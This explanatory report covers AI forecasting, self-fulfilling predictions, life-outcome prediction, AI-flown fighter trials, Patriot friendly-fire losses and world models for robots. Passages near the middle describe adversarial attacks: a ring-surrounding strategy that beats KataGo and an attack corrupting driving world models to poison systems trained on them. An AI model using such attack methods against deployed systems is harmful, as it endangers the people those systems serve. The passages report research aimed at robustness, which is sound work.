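The latest gap is equivalent to the difference between 59.8% and 60%, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. The professionals can discuss their forecasts with each other, so Good Judgment's objection about people working alone largely doesn't apply to this contest. The best individual forecasters may still have a small lead over the bots, since four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot.

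Much of the machines' skill seems to come from doing more research. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) estimates that a language model can do a week's worth of human research in half an hour. An agent from Preseen, a company de Neufville works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and checked Vatican newsletters for another. De Neufville also notes that such agents are sometimes overconfident and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

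*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as whether a party will win an election. It lists conditional forecasts, such as how that party's win would change the chance of a stock market crash, as a remaining challenge.

To plan, an AI system needs to predict how people would respond to its actions. Accurate forecasts of what usually happens can mislead it. For example, people who call an ambulance are more likely to die within a week than people who don't, but that doesn't mean calling one raises their risk. Most forecasting results so far come from observers who have no influence on the outcome, so these results don't show that an AI could predict how people would respond to its own actions.

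### Forecasts that change what happens

Suppose 1,000 drivers could use the bridge from the start of this section, and a public forecast of $N$ cars persuades $N/2$ of them to go another way. A forecast of 1,000 then brings only 500 cars, and a forecast of 500 brings 750. To be right, the app has to find a number that stays true once drivers have heard it:

$$N = 1{,}000 - \frac{N}{2}, \qquad \text{so } N \approx 667$$

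In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon showed that an election forecast can in principle allow for its own effect on voters in the same way, as long as their response changes smoothly with the forecast. If the response jumps at some point, there may be no correct forecast. If every driver avoids the bridge when the app forecasts more than 500 cars and uses it otherwise, any forecast will be wrong. A forecast of 800 leaves the bridge empty, and a forecast of 300 fills it with 1,000 cars. The guesser has the same problem with a hider who always does the opposite of what the guesser predicts.

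Sometimes more than one forecast could come true. If a trusted forecaster announces that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. If the forecaster says the bank is safe, customers may leave their money there and the bank may survive. Either forecast would then earn a perfect Brier score, so a forecaster judged only on accuracy has no reason to prefer the harmless one.

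Private forecasts avoid this problem until someone acts on them. A trader can profit from a secret prediction, but large trades move the price and reveal part of the prediction. De Neufville expects AI to make detailed forecasts available to almost everyone. That would make such effects more common, especially if millions of people rely on the same few systems.

### Predicting a child's next six years

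World events may be easier to forecast than a single life. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested how well life outcomes can be predicted, using a long-running study of American families, each with a child born around 2000. The data included 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, from interviews, psychological tests and home visits between the child's birth and age nine. In a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used the data to try to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

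The organisers gave the teams the outcomes for half of the families and tested them on families from the other half. They measured accuracy with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the true outcome for family $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the prediction, and $\bar y$ is the average outcome in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, and giving every family the average scores 0.

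The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At a score of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average every time. At 0.05, it is about 2.5% smaller. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries and better than many others. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, plus an earlier measure of the same outcome or a closely related one.

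Better methods would probably not have helped much with these data. The teams used many different techniques, but their predictions were closer to each other than the best ones were to the actual outcomes. They also tended to fail on the same families, mostly those with unusual outcomes, such as a child with very high or very low grades. Combining the teams' predictions improved accuracy only slightly.

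The teams had outcomes for only about 2,100 families, or one family for every six variables, so an algorithm could easily fit coincidences rather than real patterns. The organisers had also removed genetic and geographic information to protect privacy. The result doesn't establish how predictable these lives would be with better data.

Predictions were probably limited in part by events in the six years after the last interview. A parent could fall ill or lose a job in that time, and a survey taken when the child was nine could not record it. In 2024 Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues published interviews with 40 of the families. They concluded that many life outcomes will be hard to predict even with complex algorithms and large datasets, partly because some causes go unmeasured and partly because algorithms can't learn every pattern from the cases available.

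Later work with more data has done better on a different task. In 2023, Germans Savcisens and colleagues presented life2vec, a network trained on detailed health and employment records for millions of Danes. They tested whether it could predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. Half the people in the sample did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and life2vec was right about 78% of the time. This improved on earlier methods but doesn't overturn the Fragile Families result, because medical records contain much stronger clues about death than a childhood survey does about grades or eviction.

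The challenge also had no human forecasters, so nobody knows whether a teacher or social worker who knew the families would have beaten the algorithms. In practice, a social worker can correct her predictions, for example when she notices on a monthly visit that the rent is overdue.

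## When would a general world model do better than a narrow tactical system?

The social worker can notice the overdue rent because she isn't limited to a fixed list of measurements. A narrow tactical system is, and keeping the list short is part of what makes the system fast. A planner with a general world model could take in much more and work out consequences its designers never considered, but this would take time. No existing model is fully general, so the right-hand column describes planners that use the broadest models so far.

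| | Narrow tactical system | Planner with a broad world model |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | About 20 ms for Ace, 40 ms for Swift | From 11 ms in simple simulations to minutes with generated video |
| Horizon | Plans a fraction of a second ahead, if at all; training builds in later consequences | Adjustable, until the model's errors grow too large |
| Range of tasks | One | Many in principle, but today usually one robot or game |
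| Training data | Millions of simulated attempts, plus a little real data to correct the simulator | Up to a million hours of video, plus recordings of actions |
| Response to novelty | Copes only with variations close to its training | Can compare new plans, but its predictions are least reliable in new situations |
| Ease of testing | Engineers can list the conditions and repeat them thousands of times | Too many conditions to list, and errors may be hidden in a latent state |

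### Five dogfights in a simulator

In August 2020 an AI agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights. The match concluded the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the agent won with quick kills at the *merge*, when two fighters meet and pass each other. The pilot survived the first few merges only in the last dogfight, by turning hard out of the plane of the fight.

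The rules made fast, precise aiming very valuable. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain that a fighter did damage whenever its opponent was inside a cone 2 degrees wide in front of its nose, between about 150 and 900 metres away. At 300 metres the cone is about 10 metres across, roughly the wingspan of an F-16. Two jets closing head-on at 540 metres per second would pass through the whole range in

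$$\frac{760 \text{ metres}}{540 \text{ metres per second}} \approx 1.4 \text{ seconds}$$

In 1.4 seconds, an agent that acts 50 times a second can adjust its aim 70 times, while a pilot who takes 0.2 seconds to react can respond to new information about seven times.

The simulator also gave the agents the opponent's exact position, movement and damage. The pilot's virtual-reality headset displayed similar information, but the pilot still had to read it. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that such perfect information was unrealistic. The early simulations also had no rule against manoeuvres that would break the aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the agents had not yet learned the rules that pilots follow in combat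 training.

Another company's method produced a similar result. Lockheed Martin's agent came second in the tournament and won its match against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. Pope and colleagues trained it by model-free learning against 30 other opponents and itself. When they moved the agent to a different type of graphics chip, its outputs changed by about a millionth. As in the pinball example, the differences grew, and some wins became losses. The team fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places.

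A broader model would have helped little during the merge. A planner as fast as Zhengrong's could have made 18 decisions in 1.4 seconds, while V-JEPA 2-AC's could not have finished one. A planner might have helped earlier by choosing an approach that avoided a head-on pass against an opponent with better aim. The human pilot partly solved that problem within five fights, while the agent kept using the policy it had learned beforehand.

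### What the flights of the X-62A tested

In December 2022, AI agents began flying a real fighter, the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 with safety pilots aboard. The first AI flights used simulated opponents and weapons, and DARPA (2023) reported some differences from the results in simulation. In September 2023, the X-62A flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (about 540 metres per second).

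The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, according to the U.S. Air Force. This is good evidence that an agent trained in simulation can fly a fighter safely near another aircraft. The Air Force has classified the results of the dogfights, so outsiders can't use them to judge whether the agent fights better than a pilot.

The flights also did not require the AI to find its opponent unaided. The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies* reports that the F-16 sent its position and movements to the X-62A over a data link. The data were noisier than in the simulator, but a real enemy would not send any. In a later account, an Air Force spokesman said people had locked on to the targets while the AI flew.

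Losing track of an opponent even briefly can be serious. If an F-16 turns at 9 *g*, about the limit of its design, then after two seconds it will be about

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 88 \times 2^2 \approx 180 \text{ metres}$$

from where it would have been in straight flight. The cone in the simulated dogfights was only about 30 metres across at its maximum range. A tracking filter that assumed straight flight would therefore point the aircraft in the wrong direction. A model that knew how pilots behave in the opponent's position could narrow down where to look. It could also run alongside the policy that flies the aircraft, so it wouldn't have to slow that policy down.

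*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists other things the X-62A had not yet faced, including real sensors, uncooperative opponents and missions other than air-to-air combat. Tests in April 2026 partly addressed the lack of real sensors. An AI agent used live infrared data to lock on to and intercept a crewed T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. Intercepting an aircraft is simpler than out-fighting one. The next upgrade will add a radar and more computing power, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026).

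DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had also flown a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. The agency's next programme will test teams of aircraft fighting beyond visual range. These fights can last minutes instead of seconds, and each side has to guess what the other is planning. A planner would therefore have more time and more to contribute, but it would need a good model of the enemy. DARPA's programme manager said many hard questions remained about how well combat AI would perform and whether people could trust it.

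### How Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft

Patriot, an American air-defence system, did well at its main job during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

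But on 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that appeared to be targeting the aircraft, but nobody was hurt.

In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published the findings of its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot software had classified the aircraft as an *anti-radiation missile*, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight path matched the software's stored description of one. That description covered such missiles from all over the world, when it should have been based on the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United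 States, so the crew knew little about other aircraft in the area.

The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

A system that is right almost every time can still make such mistakes when real threats are rare. The Defense Science Board noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, and that Patriot batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Suppose the software mistook a friendly aircraft for an anti-radiation missile on one sortie in 10,000. It would raise about four false alarms during the campaign, and if the enemy fired no such missiles, every alarm would be false.

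A broader model could have helped by taking into account which weapons Iraq had, how many friendly aircraft were in the air and where they were likely to be flying. But it would have needed that information, and the isolated battery lacked some of it. Delay would have been much less of a problem than in a dogfight, because the crew had a minute to decide. Even V-JEPA 2-AC's planner, which takes 16 seconds per decision, could have finished in that time.

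Waiting also has a cost if the missile is real. Suppose that ten more seconds would reveal 80% of friendly aircraft but let through 5% of missiles that the battery would otherwise have stopped. If both mistakes cost equally many lives and $p$ is the probability that the target is a missile, waiting saves lives on average when

$$0.8\,(1-p) > 0.05\,p, \qquad \text{so } p < 0.94$$

With these invented figures, the crew should wait even if they are 90% sure the target is a missile. In a heavy attack, a ten-second delay could let through far more than 5%, so firing automatically might be better. The Defense Science Board noted that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but recommended giving operators more control.

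### Go programs that lose to strange strategies

People who beat machines in contests often do so by finding situations the designers did not expect. In *AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack*, Bunker and Bunker (2026) compare the 2025 drone-racing victory to AlphaGo's wins over human Go champions in 2016 and 2017. The comparison is also a reason for caution, because later Go programs had a weakness that ordinary opponents had never exposed.

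In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained an agent to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. During training, the agent used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but human amateurs could beat it.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker's main strategy is to let KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then gradually surround the ring from outside. KataGo fails to defend the ring in time and loses all of it, and often the game. One of the researchers learned the strategy and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs.

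KataGo looks ahead using the exact rules of Go, so it already has a perfect transition function. But it can misjudge positions, and a search guided by those judgements can overlook a threat. Looking further ahead did not remove this weakness, since the attack could beat KataGo even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. At 8,000 positions a second, about MuZero's pace in Go, such a search would take about 20 minutes per move.

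KataGo's developers trained it on examples of the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that this made the attack harder but did not stop new versions of it. A retrained attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. The developers then trained KataGo further, and another attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, which searched 65,536 positions per move. The new attacks used different shapes inside the ring, and a person could easily deal with all of them.

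People can handle these shapes because they know that a group of any shape is in danger when it is running out of empty points. KataGo seems to have learned something that works for the shapes in its practice games but fails for some rings. A broader idea of capture would help more than a longer search or more examples of the same trick. It wouldn't necessarily slow the program, because training could build it into the network. But nobody has shown that a general world model would learn this idea reliably.

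### General models can be fooled too

Attackers can target a broad model in more ways because it accepts more kinds of input. Tran describes an attack from February 2026 on world models that generate driving video. The attackers altered the spatial data the models used, which made vehicles appear or disappear and shifted lanes. Evaluators judged the attack successful in up to 55% of trials, although the videos still looked normal. When researchers trained a driving system on the corrupted videos, its planning became about 20% worse. An attacker could therefore damage a narrow system indirectly, by corrupting the general model that generates its training data.

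A general model is also harder to search for such weaknesses. Engineers need 100,000 simulated flights to test a drone in every combination of five conditions, such as wind and light, with ten settings for each. For ten conditions they need 10 billion, and a household or a street has many more than ten.

A narrow system can pass all its tests and still fail if its simulator is wrong, as Ace's simulator was about fast smashes. Tran notes that the US Defense Department's testing manual requires tests under attack but does not require checks of the simulated world in which a system was trained. This gap would matter even more for a system trained inside a learned model, because the model's errors are harder to find than a faulty drag formula.

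### Slow planning with fast control

Designers can combine the two approaches by having a slow planner set goals for a fast controller. The planner uses information about the whole scene to choose each goal. The controller combines the current goal with the latest sensor readings many times a second, without waiting for the planner to choose the next one.

In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the programme's manager proposed a human version of this for air combat, in which AI would fly the dogfight while the pilot handled strategy and supervised several aircraft. Lockheed's agent already used two levels. Ten times a second, a *policy selector* chose one of three policies, which then controlled the aircraft 50 times a second. One policy manoeuvred to get behind the opponent, one shot aggressively and one shot more cautiously. In tests, the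 combination did at least as well against each opponent as the best single policy, and often much better.

Helix, a control system for humanoid robots made by the company Figure, is a physical example. In the version Figure introduced in February 2025, a large network interpreted camera images and spoken instructions 7 to 9 times a second. It passed a compact code to a smaller network, which controlled the robot's upper body 200 times a second. In January 2026 Figure presented Helix 02, which controls the whole body and adds a third network that runs 1,000 times a second to maintain balance and coordinate movement.

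A planner with a world model could replace Helix's large network, which doesn't compare predicted futures, without changing how often the lower levels run.

The planner has to express its goals in a form that stays useful until the next one arrives. Suppose a robot is handing a cup to someone whose hand is moving at half a metre per second. If the goal is a fixed point in space, it is out of date by

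$$0.5 \times 0.125 \approx 0.06 \text{ metres}$$

after an eighth of a second, and by 8 metres after 16 seconds. If the goal is "bring the cup to the hand", the controller can follow the hand for as long as its cameras can see it. The gaze heuristic works for a similar reason, because it tells the fielder how to respond to the ball instead of where to run.

A combination of safe parts can also be unsafe. Each of the three policies in Lockheed's agent had learned to avoid flying too low, but Pope and colleagues still penalised the selector for low flight, because switching between policies at the wrong moments could crash the aircraft. Engineers can add a separate safety system that overrides every other level. The F-16 already has one that takes control when a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, and it has saved several lives.

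The controller can react quickly only in ways it has learned. If a child runs in front of a robot whose controller was never trained to avoid people, the planner may detect the danger but be too slow to prevent a collision. A fast controller therefore needs its own training for emergencies, even when a general planner directs it.

### Which jobs suit which design

A narrow system is better when the task stays the same, the response must come within a fraction of a second, and engineers can simulate nearly everything that matters. Returning a table tennis ball and inflating an airbag are examples. A general model would add delay and more ways to fail, and its knowledge of other tasks would go unused.

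A planner with a broader model is more useful when goals change, when early choices limit later ones, or when nobody thought to simulate the situation. An ambulance dispatcher faces all three during a flood. Roads close one after another, sending a crew to one patient leaves another waiting, and last year's journey times are no longer reliable. The dispatcher can also spend several seconds on a decision that affects the next half hour. The advantage depends on the model being accurate enough about flooded roads, for which it may have little data.

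Some jobs require both fast reactions and a broad understanding of the situation. Patriot had to intercept missiles within seconds, which a narrow system did well, but it also had to decide whether a target was a missile at all, which depended on events its radar couldn't show. Treating the whole job as a reaction task risks shooting down friendly aircraft, as Patriot did with a British Tornado in 2003, but sending every decision through a slow planner may let a missile through.

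A narrow system can also later handle some situations that first needed a general model. Once a general model predicts an unfamiliar situation well enough, engineers can use it to train a fast policy for that situation, as Dreamer trains its policy on rollouts generated by its world model. A robot could then respond to a running child without planning first, provided that the simulated child moved like a real one.

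## What would it take to build a world model for the open world?

A world model can simulate a child's movements realistically only if it has learned how children run and how they react when a machine brakes or swerves in front of them. Data that teach a model such things are one of several things an agent would need to work in ordinary streets and homes.

RoboJEPA, a family of robot world models from Meta and several Canadian research groups, is a useful reference point. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained versions with 22 million to 8 billion parameters and published detailed measurements in *RoboJEPA*.

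| Requirement | State at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sensing | Partly met. RoboJEPA uses one or two camera views and the robot's own position, with no separate input for touch |
| Data on actions and their effects | Scarce. RoboJEPA had 6,692 hours |
| Lasting memory | Minutes at best. Genie 3 uses up to one minute of earlier frames |
| Several time scales | Mostly unmet. RoboJEPA predicts one short step at a time |
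| Honest uncertainty | Weak. RoboJEPA predicts a single future, with no probability |
| Learning after deployment | Rare outside research |
| Fast enough planning | Met in simple simulations (11 milliseconds for Fast-JEPA). RoboJEPA needs several seconds, even on several graphics chips |

A household robot that has to find the keys where it left them yesterday must remember their location for 24 hours, while Genie 3's memory lasts one minute. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing memory by having an agent move an object, leave the scene and come back to see whether the object is still there. World Labs' Atlas partly solves the memory problem by attaching each image to a position in 3D space and using more than a hundred images at once, so a scene stays the same whichever way the camera moves. This works for walls and furniture, but an old image of the table can't show that someone has since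 taken the keys.

A robot might have to predict within milliseconds whether a pan will slip, and also predict ten minutes ahead whether it will boil dry. At five steps a second, ten minutes is 3,000 steps, but RoboJEPA used rollouts of at most ten steps in training.

Learning on the job is possible in principle. Zholus and colleagues cite DayDreamer, a 2023 project in which physical robots learned to walk and handle objects using Dreamer. But a robot has to act to learn anything new. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) points out that retraining a video generator on its own output adds no evidence. Learning on the job also complicates safety testing, because the model keeps changing after it passes the test.

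### Hours of watching and hours of doing

| System | Video | Recordings with actions |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | More than 1,000,000 hours | Less than 62 hours |
| RoboJEPA | 15,022 hours, counting every camera | 6,692 hours |
| Dreamer 4, for one video game | 2,541 hours | 100 hours gave most of the benefit |

A person watching 16 hours a day would need about 171 years to watch V-JEPA 2's training video, but only four days to watch its robot recordings. RoboJEPA's robot recordings would take about 14 months. They cover 12 kinds of robot, but two collections supply four-fifths of the hours. RoboJEPA also benefits from earlier training on video because it builds on an encoder from the V-JEPA family.

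LeCun argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online, as reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). A four-year-old who has been awake for 12 hours a day has had about 17,500 hours of experience. V-JEPA 2 was trained on nearly 60 times as many hours of video, but it still did little better than guessing at spotting impossible events in IntPhys 2. The comparison is rough, because a child's eyes take in far more than a small video clip contains. But children also push, drop and throw things, so the amount they watch is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

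Zhang and colleagues call recordings of actions the scarcest input, because developers have to operate machines to get them and can't collect them from the web. A thousand robots working eight hours a day would produce a million hours in 125 days. A large company could afford this, though it would be expensive, and companies that already run fleets of robots or cars have a head start. But a million hours of robots repeating what they already do well might add little.

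### Why watching leaves the effects of actions uncertain

Suppose a model learns from silent dashboard video of 1,000 cars passing a parked van. In 100 cases, a child is about to run out from behind the van. The camera can't see the child, but most drivers in those cases hear a shout and brake hard.

| Situation | Cars | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Child, driver brakes hard | 90 | 18 |
| Child, driver doesn't brake | 10 | 8 |
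| No child, driver brakes hard | 10 | 0 |
| No child, driver doesn't brake | 890 | 0 |

In these recordings, 18% of the cars that braked hit someone, compared with 0.9% of those that didn't. A model that learned these frequencies would predict that braking makes a collision 20 times as likely. In fact, braking cuts the risk from 80% to 20% when there is a child. The child is a *confounder*, something that influences both the action and the result.

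To choose well, a planner needs to know what would happen if it made the car brake whether or not anyone had heard a shout. Statisticians write this as $do(\text{brake})$:

$$P(\text{collision} \mid \text{brake}) = \frac{18}{100} = 18\%$$

$$P(\text{collision} \mid do(\text{brake})) = 0.1 \times \frac{18}{90} + 0.9 \times 0 = 2\%$$

If no car ever braked, the risk would be 0.1 × 80% = 8%. More video of the same kind would only make the misleading 18% more precise. A microphone might pick up the shout, so better sensing can sometimes remove a confounder.

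Ordinary video doesn't record the actions either. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) presents latent actions, like those the original Genie learned, as a way to make up for the missing data. But knowing the actions isn't enough. The table shows who braked, and its frequencies are still misleading because it leaves out why they braked.

Training on skilled behaviour causes a related problem. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* points out that experts choose actions that already suit the scene, so a model can predict the usual result while ignoring the command. If every recorded driver stops at red lights, a model can predict that the car will stop even when the command is to accelerate, and testing it on the recordings will never reveal the mistake.

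The remedy for this problem is to intervene in what the car does. On a test track with a dummy in place of the child, engineers could toss a coin to decide whether the car brakes, so that braking no longer depends on what the driver has noticed. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* calls for recordings that include failed actions and different actions from the same starting point. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, and adds that passive video also leaves hidden states and the probabilities of outcomes uncertain.

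Kim and colleagues provide a rule for how many recordings to add. Suppose there are $n$ recordings of a situation with $k$ possible actions, and $\pi$ is the share in which someone took a particular action. The training method gives rare actions extra weight, up to a limit $M$. The number of missing recordings of that action is then

$$n \times \left( \frac{1}{kM} - \pi \right)$$

or zero if this is negative. With 1,000 recordings, five possible actions and a limit of 10, each action should appear at least 20 times. If drivers swerved only four times, the engineers need 16 more swerves. Another thousand recordings of ordinary driving wouldn't close the gap, because swerves would still make up only 0.4% of the total.

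### What more computing achieves

Zholus and colleagues used between $2 \times 10^{19}$ and $9.5 \times 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations to train each RoboJEPA model. The largest figure, which doesn't include the earlier training of the encoder, is about a third of what OpenAI reported for its language model GPT-3 in 2020.

The researchers compared the models' predictions with what happened over nine steps in unfamiliar scenes. If $C$ is the number of operations, the lowest error achieved at each level of computing closely followed

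$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\alpha - \gamma \ln C}$$

$E$ is the error that would remain no matter how much computing the developers used. The researchers fitted the curve to models with up to 2 billion adjustable numbers, then checked it on the 4-billion and 8-billion models. The curve's predictions for real-robot scenes were off by 0.0006 on average, compared with 0.002 for a standard scaling law, which has no $\gamma$.

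With the published values, the error is about 0.29 at $10^{20}$ operations, 0.23 at $10^{22}$ and 0.22 at $10^{23}$. $E$ is also about 0.22, so unlimited computing would lower the error by only another 2 or 3%. Zholus and colleagues conclude that they have got nearly all they can from their data and will probably need more, and more varied, recordings of robots in action.

That limit applies to one way of training. When the researchers lengthened the practice rollouts from two steps to ten and added sharper images in the final stage of training, the estimated minimum error fell. These changes also helped in a task where the arm had to get around a kitchen appliance. Before the changes, smaller models often beat larger ones at this task, even though larger models generally predicted better over nine steps.

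New skills appeared in simulated kitchens as computing increased:

| Skill | Operations needed |
|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a target position | About $10^{20}$ |
| Do the same while holding an object | About $3 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Get around an obstacle | $10^{21}$ to $10^{22}$ |
| Push an object towards a target | About $10^{22}$ |

Pushing an object took about a hundred times as much computing as moving a gripper. None of the tasks involved people, so we can't use these thresholds to estimate how much computing it would take to anticipate a child in the street.

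On a real robot arm, the largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts to grasp an object, 50% of attempts to lift one and 27% of attempts to pick one up and place it elsewhere. The model half its size succeeded in 60%, 30% and 21%. The larger model did better on all three tasks, but was still far below human level.

Other studies also find that larger models predict better, but the effect on robots is less consistent:

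- In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026), more training data improved predictions of natural video but had no significant effect on how well a robot planned. Longer training did help the robot. The researchers suggest that the robot's tasks may have been too simple to reveal the benefit of better predictions.
- *$\mu_0$* (2026) describes a model that predicts how points in a scene will move. Twenty times as much data cut its error by about 5%, and a model nearly eight times as large cut it by about 11%. Features from the model raised a small robot policy's success rate from 10.6% to 25.6%, but a policy twice the size improved only from 28.3% to 30.3%.

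Companies also report steady gains from scale. According to Tran, the self-driving company Wayve found that more data and computing predictably improved its world model. World Labs reports that Atlas improves with more computing. Zholus and colleagues caution that a developer can't predict from an upward trend alone how much the next increase will help or when further increases will stop helping.

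### Four rival routes

LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which has raised about $1 billion to build models that predict descriptions of a scene instead of its pixels. AMI says its models will ignore unpredictable details and let agents plan actions within safety limits. The main argument for this approach is that it needs less data. Tran cites early tests in which such models matched generative ones with 1.5 to 6 times less data, though it is unclear whether this advantage lasts at larger scales. The advantage would matter most in fields where data are expensive, such as robotics. RoboJEPA is good evidence that the approach scales predictably. But training has to determine which details to ignore before anyone knows what the agent will be asked to do, and a detail that seems irrelevant, such as ice on the road, may turn out to be essential.

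Fei-Fei Li's World Labs and Google DeepMind generate worlds that people can see. Li argues, in an essay quoted in the Associated Press's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), that language models learn the statistical structure of text, whereas world models learn the statistical structure of space and time. If a generator can produce any street or kitchen on demand, robots can practise in far more places than engineers could build. People can also often spot mistakes in these worlds by looking at them. DeepMind's Genie 4 already lets users act in its worlds in real time.

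World Labs also demonstrates a weakness of this approach. Given one photograph of a garden, Atlas reproduced the garden accurately but invented the houses around it. With photographs of the cottage and the main house as well, it got the whole scene right. An invented house can look just as real as an accurate one, so a planner would need some indication of which parts were invented. Zhang and colleagues write that even systems with explicit 3D geometry fail to capture how a world changes.

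A third group of researchers expects language-model agents to acquire a world model as they improve. Zhu suggests that a model learns about actions and their consequences by predicting text, and that further training through interaction can strengthen this knowledge. Text has two advantages over video. It often explains why people acted as they did, which helps with confounding, and it covers rare events such as floods, which few cameras record.

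LeCun argues that language models handle symbols well but will never reach real intelligence. Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a narrower point. He told the Associated Press that picking up a mug involves geometry, motion and contact, which makes it much more complex than predicting the next word. This is a serious objection for robots that handle objects, but it matters much less for ambulance dispatch, which relies mainly on words, maps and times.

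Hand-built simulators corrected by data have the best record in physical contests, since Ace and Swift both learned in them. They also avoid the confounding in the van example, because engineers can make the simulated car brake in all 1,000 cases and then in none. The results are only as accurate as the physics written into the simulator, but engineers can correct it with real measurements, as Swift's developers did with about 50 seconds of flight data. Zhang and colleagues describe simulation of factories and cities as mature, but covering many environments is difficult because each new one takes specialists a long time to build.

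These approaches can be combined. Tran suggests that generative models could create the worlds robots train in, while models like V-JEPA 2 help the robots perceive and plan. Google's Gemini models already steer Genie 4, and World Labs offers Atlas as a way to turn video of real places into simulations for robots. A combined system would still need recordings of real actions, either to learn their effects or to check the simulator.

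### Measuring success

Researchers have many tests for robots and world models, but few show whether prediction helps a robot act. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 benchmarks. Of these, 113 measure whether an agent completes a task, and 43 score predictions or generated video without acting on them. Only four turn predictions into actions and score the result, and only 11 directly compare world models with policies that don't use one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging a world model in safety-critical use.

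One measure of success is accuracy over long rollouts. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) argues that evaluators should score whole rollouts by whether they remain good enough to base decisions on, because errors that hardly affect an average can ruin a plan. Results from RoboJEPA's obstacle task support this, since small models often beat larger ones despite predicting less accurately over nine steps. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes a more practical test, WorldGym, which runs policies inside a learned model and checks whether their estimated success matches their real-world success.

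A model also has to predict correctly what would follow from actions that nobody took. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 319 pairs of written instructions. Both instructions in a pair start from the same real image but differ in one physical detail. In one pair, a grey van drives alongside the camera car, which then either accelerates or brakes hard. The model generates a video for each instruction, and the two videos should differ in the way physics predicts. A model that produces the same convincing video for both would pass a test that scored each video separately, but it would be useless for choosing between the two actions.

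None of the nine models scored above 52%, and the four open-source ones scored about 28%. The models did best when the difference should have been easy to see, scoring 40.4% on changes in force or speed but 14.2% on changes in how slippery a surface was. The tests used written instructions, not motor commands, and another AI model scored the results, though the researchers checked its judgements against people's. Genie 4 and Atlas came out later, so the best current models may do better.

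The low score for slippery surfaces is worrying. Zhang and colleagues use skidding to illustrate a danger of learned simulators. If a model underestimates the risk of skidding in rain, a car trained in it may learn to drive too fast, and the car will still pass if the developers test it in the same model.

The most direct test of a world model is whether it leads to better decisions, especially in unfamiliar places. Kim and colleagues measured *regret*, which is how much worse the chosen action turns out than the best one available, and found that the visual quality of a model's video did not show which decisions were good. Tran cites evidence that better images improve the agents that use them. But sharper training images can help an agent on average without showing which of its decisions to trust.

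To identify those decisions, Kim and colleagues compare the chosen action with each alternative:

$$\text{score} = \text{predicted advantage} - \text{model error} \times \text{lack of data}$$

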